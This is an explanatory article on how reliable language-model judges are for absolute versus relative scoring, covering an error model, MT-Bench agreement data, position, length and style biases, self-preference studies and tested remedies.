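# How reliable are absolute and relative scores when language models grade language models?

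## What a judge's score contains

LLM-as-a-judge means using one large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to grade the output of another. The grading model is called the judge, and the model or system it grades is the target. Developers use judges because many outputs have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against its tests, but it cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear, and people who can are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and studied it systematically. It has since become routine, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists model-based graders, code-based checks and human reviewers as the usual ways to grade an AI agent.

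People use a judge's scores to measure a target's level (how good it is and whether it meets a required standard) or to compare two versions (whether the new one is better than the old one, and by how much). A judge can be good enough for one purpose and not the other, because errors in its scores affect levels and comparisons differently.

### From prompt to score

A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes how a judge produces a score. The software fills a template with the question, the tested model's answer, a criterion and grading instructions. By default, the judge writes some reasoning and ends with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. The software searches the reply for the last grade in that format and converts it to a number. If it finds none,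 it leaves the answer unscored. The tested model's result is the average over all scored questions.

The criterion, or rubric, is the written standard. It can be narrow, such as requiring the answer to name Paris as the capital of France, or broad, such as asking the judge to weigh helpfulness and depth. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. Even with a precise rubric, the grade of a borderline answer can change from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

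A judge's score has no fixed unit. A 7 out of 10 is text that a particular model generated in reply to a particular prompt. Another model, or the same model with a reworded prompt, may give the same answer a 5.

### Scoring alone and comparing in pairs

A pointwise score is a number or label for one output on its own. In Zheng and colleagues' pointwise prompt, the judge receives one question and one answer, considers qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. A pairwise comparison is a verdict on which of two outputs, shown together, is better. Their pairwise prompt lists the same qualities but includes two answers, and the judge picks a winner or declares a tie. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and to avoid position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the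 prompt. Either prompt can include a reference answer.

Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten targets and 780 for forty. Pointwise scoring needs only one grading per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison has other limits. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, from the American research organisation RAND, points out that some open-ended tasks do not supply a pair to compare. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) observe in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that the verdict "A beats B" cannot record that both are bad.

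A relative score can be either a pairwise verdict or the difference between two pointwise scores that the judge gave separately. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) treats both as usable evidence about which target is better, but the two can disagree. Suppose one target earns 8 on each of ten questions, while another earns 9 on eight of them and 1 on the other two. The second target wins 80% of the comparisons but has the lower average, 7.4 against 8.0. This can happen without any judging error, because the two measures weigh rare, severe failures differently. In computational experiments with standard metrics, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found that average scores gave more reliable overall rankings but could underrate strong models that made rare, serious errors.

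### An error model

A simple linear model is enough to separate the errors that matter from those that do not:

score = offset + slope × quality + target-specific bias + noise

Quality is the score that the human standard would assign. The offset, also called severity or leniency, is the constant amount by which the judge scores above or below that standard. The slope is the number of points the judge's score rises for each point of real quality. A slope below 1 produces score compression, which puts good and bad work closer together than they should be. Target-specific bias is an error that is larger for one target than for another. Style bias, a tendency to reward length, formatting or tone apart from quality, is a common source when one target uses the favoured style more than the other. Noise is random variation from output to output, and its effect shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

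Now let the same judge, with the same prompt, grade targets A and B, and subtract B's average from A's. The offset appears in both averages and drops out:

score difference = slope × quality difference + difference in target-specific bias + noise

Take two targets with true quality 6 and 7, and enough questions to make the noise negligible.

| Errors in the judge | Weaker target (true 6) | Stronger target (true 7) | Stronger minus weaker |
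|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Offset of −1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Slope of 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Slope of 0.5, style bonus of 0.8 for the weaker target | 3.8 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| All of these together | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

The offset makes both absolute scores wrong by a point and a half, but it cancels out when they are compared. This holds only if the same judge grades both targets with the same prompt. If a lenient judge grades A and a strict judge grades B, the difference between their offsets is added to the measured difference between A and B.

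A slope of 0.5 halves the gap but, like any positive slope, keeps the order. If the noise stays the same size, detecting the smaller gap takes four times as many outputs. A slope above 1 would exaggerate the improvement.

Only the target-specific bias can reverse the order, and it does so when the weaker target's bonus exceeds the slope times the quality gap, which is 0.5 here. With a slope of 1, the same bonus of 0.8 would have left the stronger target ahead, 7.0 to 6.8. Compression therefore matters more than its effect alone suggests, because it reduces the bias needed to change the winner.

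Real scores can be very compressed. Sood reanalysed the scores that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had given to 480 chatbot answers, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. The judge gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation and spreads he reports imply that the judge's score rose by only about 0.23 for each point of reference score, though errors in GPT-5's scores would also lower this figure. When the judge gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time. When the judge's scores tied, they gave almost no guide to which answer was better.

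The same algebra covers judges that only label outputs good or bad. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a judge that labels 90% of good outputs as good (its sensitivity) and 95% of bad outputs as bad (its specificity). If those rates hold for both the old and the new version of a product, a real improvement of 2.0 percentage points appears as 1.7, which is compression with a slope of 0.85. If the judge's sensitivity is instead three points lower for the new version alone, and 65% of that version's outputs are truly good, the judge wrongly labels another 1.95% of that version's outputs as bad. The improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a loss of 0.25. Running more tasks makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

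### Agreement in order and agreement in level

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with human scores on the same outputs, but some popular statistics cannot detect a constant offset between the two. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the outputs matches the human ranking. Subtracting 1.5 from every judge score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correlation stays the same. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, but it also stays the same after adding a constant to all the judge's scores or multiplying them all by a positive number. Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between judge and human scores, is sensitive to both changes.

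Suppose humans give five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives them 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Both correlations are 1, and the mean absolute error is 1.5. If the judge instead gives half of each human score, the correlations are still 1 and the error is 3. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports absolute error beside correlation because correlation misses such errors. Mean absolute error does not show whether the judge scores too high or too low, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) adds signed bias, the average of judge score minus human score, which is negative for a harsh judge.

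A low absolute error is not enough either. A judge that gives every answer a 6 will be off by an average of only two thirds of a point on answers that deserve 5, 6 and 7, but its scores don't show which answer is best. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) makes the same argument for reporting both kinds of statistic.

Both kinds can miss target-specific bias when researchers pool outputs from many targets, because a bonus for one target may barely change the overall figures. To find it, researchers need to compute the signed bias for each target separately.

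### Relative and absolute error

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, formalizes the distinction between order and level. It splits the variance in scores into a part due to real differences between the things measured and parts due to the conditions of measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that grade learners' English. Relative error, which matters for rankings and correlations, includes whatever changes the order of the responses, such as two judges ranking the same pair of essays in opposite orders. Absolute error, which matters for a pass mark, also includes whatever moves every score up or down together, such as a severe judge or a prompt wording that makes grading stricter.

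Kishore illustrates this with simulated scores that are more reliable for ranking responses than for measuring their absolute level. Real differences between responses have a variance of 1.089. For a single rating by one model with one prompt, errors that change the ranking have a total variance of 0.386, so the share of variance that is signal is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. For absolute scores, differences in severity add another 0.139 of error variance, which lowers the share to 0.67.

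When the aim is to compare AI systems, the thing measured is the target, not the individual answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what follows. Error that comes from the choice of questions shrinks as questions accumulate. Error that comes from particular judges favouring particular targets does not, because every new question goes to the same judge. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of a ranking can rise no further than

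variance between targets / (variance between targets + target-by-judge variance)

where 1 would be perfect. For questions from MT-Bench, the 2023 benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, scored pointwise on a generic 0–5 rubric by current judges, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.798. In pairwise comparisons against a fixed baseline, with each pair shown in both orders, the estimate was 0.986, though from only 11 systems.

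These coefficients measure whether judges agree with one another, and target-by-judge variance captures only the bias on which they differ. A bias that all judges share looks like signal. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making the judges' scores, but not the human scores, rise with response length. Reliability was high, and the averaged judge scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average. Adding judges to the panel would not have exposed the bias. Kishore detected it only by regressing the gap between judge and human scores on length, which showed 0.23 points of excess score for each standard deviation of extra length, about ten words.

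### From verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts come as wins and losses, and most leaderboards convert them into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952; as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes, it also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each target has a strength θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

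P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Two targets of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the stronger target a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The fitted model can then rank targets that the judge never compared directly. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C equally often, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing. Multiplying them gives odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time.

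These strengths include any favouritism the judge has. Katoch and colleagues extend the formula with a term for position and a term for each judge's affinity for each target. The affinity term adds to θ, so a single judge's verdicts are not enough to tell a strong target from a favoured one. Using verdicts from MT-Bench, they estimated judges' affinity for models from their own developer's family at 0.411, enough to turn an even match into a 60% win rate. They gave no margin of error for that figure.

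The model, however, has no term for a judge's offset or for a level. Only differences between strengths enter the formula, so adding 100 to every θ changes no prediction. To get definite numbers, analysts fix one target's strength at 0, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) does, and measure the others from there. In the example above, fixing C at 0 puts B at about 1.1 and A at about 2.2. Three excellent targets or three bad ones could produce those strengths.

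## MT-Bench: scores and comparisons side by side

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's judgments of chatbot answers matched people's. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. In one writing question, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions. They ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions.

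GPT-4 then graded the answers both pointwise, from 1 to 10, and in pairs. Averaged over the 160 turns, it gave its own answers 8.99, GPT-3.5's 7.94 and LLaMA-13B's 2.61. As the human standard, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes for a winner or a tie. Because these people didn't score individual answers, the researchers had to convert GPT-4's pointwise scores into comparisons to check them against the votes, counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

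### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement between two kinds of judge as the chance that a randomly chosen judge of each kind would give the same verdict on a random question. They calculated it once with ties counted as a verdict and once excluding every comparison that either judge had called a tie. The results here are for the first turn, and the second-turn results differ by no more than four points.

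| Who is compared | Agreement with ties (guessing: 33%) | Agreement without ties (guessing: 50%) | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 pairwise and a human | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| GPT-4 pointwise and a human | 60% | 85% | 739 of 1,280 |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |
| GPT-4 pairwise and GPT-4 pointwise | 70% | 97% | 662 of 1,138 |

When pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison both gave a clear verdict, they matched human judgments equally well and almost always agreed with each other. The difference was that pointwise scoring produced more ties.

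When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, partly because of how agreement is calculated. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. A judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual voters 90% of the time, the highest rate possible, compared with 85% for GPT-4. When ties were included, the highest possible rate was 81% and GPT-4 reached 66%, so the gap was 15 points instead of 5.

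The average also depends on which chatbots took part. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of the comparisons between the most evenly matched chatbots, and on nearly all of them when one chatbot was far better. When a developer compares two versions of the same product, agreement is usually closer to 70%.

### The swap test

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues showed a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. A judge is consistent if it picks the same answer both times, and shows position bias if it picks whichever answer comes first both times. They deliberately made the test hard by running GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn question to produce the two answers, which often differed little in quality.

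GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Part of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A", since its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2% when it had to give two scores instead of naming a winner. Position bias can therefore affect scores too when a judge grades both answers in one prompt.

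Position bias was worst when the two answers were close in quality. With GPT-4 as judge, 98.8% of verdicts between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B stayed the same when the answers were swapped, but only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did. Verdicts were also more consistent in maths and coding (86%) than in the humanities (36%).

The researchers' remedy was to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer won both times, and call anything else a tie. This doubles the number of calls to the judge and discards many verdicts. In the test with near-identical answers, it would turn 35% of GPT-4's comparisons and about three quarters of Claude-v1's into ties.

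The loss also occurred on ordinary questions. Zheng and colleagues took about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Without ties, there were 1,944 comparisons between GPT-4 and the visitors, 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude. On these, all three judges agreed with visitors at similar rates, from 83% to 87%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time, against 54% and 53% for the other two. An agreement rate without ties overstates the reliability of a judge that seldom reaches a stable verdict, so it should be reported with the number of comparisons it is based on.

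They also proposed showing each pair only once, in random order, which requires half as many judgments. Suppose a judge follows position on 35% of pairs and prefers A to B on 60% of the rest. If each pair is shown in both orders and inconsistent verdicts count as ties, A wins 39% of pairs, B wins 26% and 35% are ties. With random order, A wins 56.5% on average and B wins 43.5%. A leads by 13 points either way. Random order is therefore enough for ranking two targets over many questions, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts came from position.

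### Length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues devised a "repetitive list" test for verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items above the originals, so a list of five points became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. The judges reliably called two identical answers a tie, so they were not picking at random. The test needs no human votes because the padding adds no information. It covers only crude repetition, so other kinds of style bias need separate tests.

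The evidence for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, was much weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not show whether the models had a self-preference bias. They had no controlled test like the padded list, because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

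Later work shows that such comparisons easily mislead. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to grade it, and may then vote for its own wrong answer out of uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge voted for the substitute nearly as often as for its own answer. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

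Some self-preference may remain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The quality of the answers cannot explain this gap, because the rankings being compared are of the same answers. However, the comparison is with the opinions of other models, not doctors.

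Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no such effect when models selected story elements from a shared list instead of writing text. They adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied. Judges may favour familiar prose more than their own ideas, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

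### Position bias in 2026

The most extensive recent check on position bias is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, the newest from March 2026. It measured the flip rates of 17 of these judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, so a judge that flips must be wrong at least once.

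| Judge | Agreement with itself on repeat runs, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
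| Mean of all 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Thirteen judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, ten of them at least 1.5 times as often. The other four, all in the table, flipped less, probably because JudgeBench is hard only for judges that cannot solve its problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the correct answer about 96% of the time, and choosing between a right and a wrong answer is probably easier for them than choosing between two decent blog posts. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning before the verdict, so the same judges might do better in normal use.

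The 9.9% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 35% in 2023, because the 2023 test used two answers from one model, while the 2026 figure covers pairs from chatbots of very different quality. Flip rates can still be high on closely matched answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of the same news articles after making the summaries nearly equal in length. When the judges had to name a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

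The favoured position varies too. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the two summaries, and the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tried, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 794 favoured the second position and one favoured the first. A correction that assumes a bonus for the first answer could therefore worsen the bias.

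Letting the judge answer "equal" doesn't reliably help either. In six of Zarei and colleagues' eight combinations, this option increased disagreement between the two orders, often because the judge answered "equal" in only one of them. It worked better to have the judge write an analysis of each summary on each criterion before offering the option. Together these steps cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without them. But the same summary then won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties in both orders. The study had no human votes, so it is unclear how many of those ties were real.

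### Consistent and wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it again on the same items. Norman and colleagues argue that a bad judge can pass this check. Their main example is Qwen 3 8B, which agreed with itself almost perfectly on repeat runs (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, choosing one position about 69% of the time. They call this a consistency–bias paradox, but it is not very surprising, because repeat runs reveal random variation and not a bias that acts the same way every time. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, whatever the quality of the answers.

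Setting a model's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its word choice, makes its verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) kept the randomness and found that their most stable judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. They tested a temperature of zero on a separate task, spotting factual errors in summaries. All three judges were slightly less accurate at zero than in an average single run with randomness, and a majority vote over three random runs was more accurate than either.

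A judge's verdict can also stay the same when the two answers swap places and still be wrong. In 2023, maths was one of the two categories in which GPT-4's verdicts were most consistent. Yet when Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Giving GPT-4 a reference answer that it had worked out separately reduced this to three of 20.

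A judge also needs to be checked against an outside standard, and the choice of standard matters. Norman and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, their judges agreed with human votes about 80% to 85% of the time but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement with a one-in-three chance of guessing right gives a kappa of 0.78. The percentages exclude ties and the kappas apparently include them, which would account for most of the difference.

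By the same formula, agreement between two humans in 2023, with ties included, was roughly 0.45 on the first turn and 0.5 on the second. The 2026 judges thus agree with MT-Bench's voters about as closely as the voters agreed with each other, so the benchmark can now do little to distinguish good judges from mediocre ones. On JudgeBench, the kappas of the same 21 judges range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranks fifth on MT-Bench, ranks twentieth. A judge that is good at predicting which answer people will like may still be poor at recognising the correct one.

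### What an 8 means

MT-Bench showed that a strong judge can pick the answer people prefer about as reliably as another person can, at least when the answers are not too close. It did not test whether the scores were too high or too low overall, because the human voters only compared answers and did not score them. If GPT-4's scores were all off by the same amount, the agreement figures would not change. There was also no human score to compare with the 8.99 that GPT-4 gave its own answers.

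Chae and colleagues' experiment on self-preference gives an example of how far absolute scores can shift when the judge changes, which Zheng and colleagues did not measure. Ten judges used the same rubric to score largely the same 300 selections of story elements from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.50 and Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02, so a score of 5 is above Claude's average but below Mistral's.

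## Adding irrelevant style to answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge is easier to mislead when it compares two answers than when it scores each one alone. It uses three "distractors", which are features that have nothing to do with the criterion the judge has to apply: an assertive tone, prolixity (longer and more complicated wording) and sycophancy (flattering or overly agreeable wording). These test subtler kinds of style bias than Zheng and colleagues' padded lists did.

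### The distractor experiment

The judges were four open-weight models, two small and two large. In pairwise comparisons, each judge saw the answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In pointwise scoring, it graded each answer from 1 to 7.

In one part of the experiment, the judge first compared pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one distractor, with instructions to change only the tone and keep every fact, number and mistake. Tripathi and colleagues counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

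The other part used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program can check whether an answer follows these instructions, and the judges were told to assess nothing else. The correct verdict for two answers that follow all three is therefore a tie.

| Judge | Flips, pairwise | Flips, pointwise | Ties on equal answers, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, pointwise |
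|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Distractors flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of pointwise ones, and the large judges did no better than the small ones. Tripathi and colleagues then gave the two large judges one answer that followed all the instructions and an assertive one that broke some of them. Pairwise accuracy was much lower than without the assertive tone, especially when the bad answer broke only one or two instructions, but pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

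The three distractors flipped pairwise verdicts at almost the same rate: 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy. It would be odd for such different tones to be equally persuasive, so some flips may come from something all the rewrites shared, such as o3-mini's more fluent prose, or from chance changes in close verdicts. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many, but the experiment did not include one. This weakens the claim about tone more than the contrast between pairwise and absolute scoring, because both methods faced the same kinds of rewrite.

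### Why a comparison magnifies small differences

A pairwise verdict records which answer is better, but not by how much. Suppose two answers both deserve a 6, but one has an assertive tone that adds 0.2 points to the judge's rating. If the judge scores them separately in whole points, it rounds 6.2 to 6 and gives both the same score. If it has to choose the better answer and finds no difference in substance, it picks the assertive one because of its tone.

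Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also found that judges favoured verbose and authoritative answers more strongly in pairwise comparisons. To counter this, they have the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same mismatch between scores and verdicts without adding any distractors. The average gap between two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one side significantly higher overall. Both judges still named winners in pairwise comparisons, and often changed their choice when the scores were nearly equal.

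Rounding also makes pointwise scores look more robust than they are. An answer that trails by a whole point must gain more than a point to overtake, so counting flips misses smaller style bonuses. The high tie rates are also weak evidence of robustness, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would tie on every pair. The test with broken instructions is more convincing because the pointwise scores in that test did separate good answers from bad ones.

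A leaderboard test by Tripathi and colleagues shows that a stable ranking can still be wrong. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and these chatbots climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking but less in the pointwise one. However, before any rewriting, the pointwise ranking had already placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six chatbots, among the bottom three.

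### Whether pointwise scoring is safer in general

Rounding scores hides real differences in quality as well as differences in style. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both pointwise and pairwise. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the pointwise scale of 0 to 100. Its pointwise scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for its pairwise verdicts. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs that tied pointwise, and GPT-5's pairwise verdicts picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Pointwise scoring achieved 21.1% of the possible gain over picking an answer at random, and pairwise comparison achieved 61.2%, though 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer raised both figures.

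Other studies disagree about which method is better:

- *MENLO* (2025), on how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, found that judges predicted human preferences up to 18 percentage points more accurately when they saw both answers together.
- *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found pointwise scoring as good or better on all three of its datasets. It gave the judge five examples and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. This produces fractional scores and so avoids most ties.
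- *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall. Many models gave every reply the same pointwise score, which made the scores useless for comparison, but one model that did vary its scores agreed with people better in pointwise scoring.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, human annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred the more accurate answer when they compared two. People therefore do not always follow Tripathi and colleagues' pattern either.

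The distractor experiment therefore supports preferring pointwise scores only when the criterion is explicit and a failure lowers the score by at least a point, as with formatting instructions. Most real differences between two similar versions of a product are smaller than that. Pairwise comparison will detect more of them, but it will also detect small differences in style, so the developer needs to check whether the new version's style has changed.

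### How large the biases are

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases in five judges, using pairs of answers that should have tied. The style pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. In the length pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long on average and meant to add no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer minus the share in which it chose the other. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference.

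| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Length preferences differ in direction as well as size, although Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50. All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

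Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04, but measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order still mattered when the answers differed. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o called 4% of pairs a tie when it judged each pair once. The share rose to 21% when Soumik ran both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily an error. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human figure is rough because the two annotators agreed with each other barely more than chance. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude always chose markdown for maths but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45).

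When two answers have equal content, even a tiny bonus for style can decide every pair. A score of 0.76 therefore shows how regularly style breaks a tie, not that the judge values formatting more than substance. To measure how much style matters, researchers have to compare its effect with that of a real fault. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Style Outweighs Substance*, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Rewriting a model's answers in a sarcastic, irritating tone cut its benchmark score by 96%, compared with 13% for making one important fact in each answer wrong.

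Measured length bias depends on the test as well as the judge. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 for length on Soumik's pairs. Norman and colleagues tested it and 20 other judges on MT-Bench, and every judge's verbosity bias was below 0.011. They concluded that the problem had shrunk greatly since 2023. But the answers in MT-Bench often differ in quality, so length affects fewer verdicts.

### Which remedies survived

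Soumik tried nine strategies and reported detailed tests of four remedies against a basic prompt: judging in both orders, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of all three. Testing each remedy with five judges gave 20 tests on the same 400 human-judged MT-Bench pairs. Even if no remedy worked, an average of one of the 20 tests would look successful by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

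The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for running 20 tests at once. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. The combined remedy's gains for two models remained significant in both of Soumik's analyses. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's to 65.2%, which was significant in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004, above the threshold of 0.0028). No remedy produced a significant gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

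Better agreement with the human verdicts did not necessarily bring less bias. Under the combined remedy, Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its length preference went from −0.12 to +0.14. GPT-4o's length preference went from −0.04 to +0.28. Part of Flash's gain in agreement probably came from calling more ties, 65 instead of 17, which was closer to the 97 in the human verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

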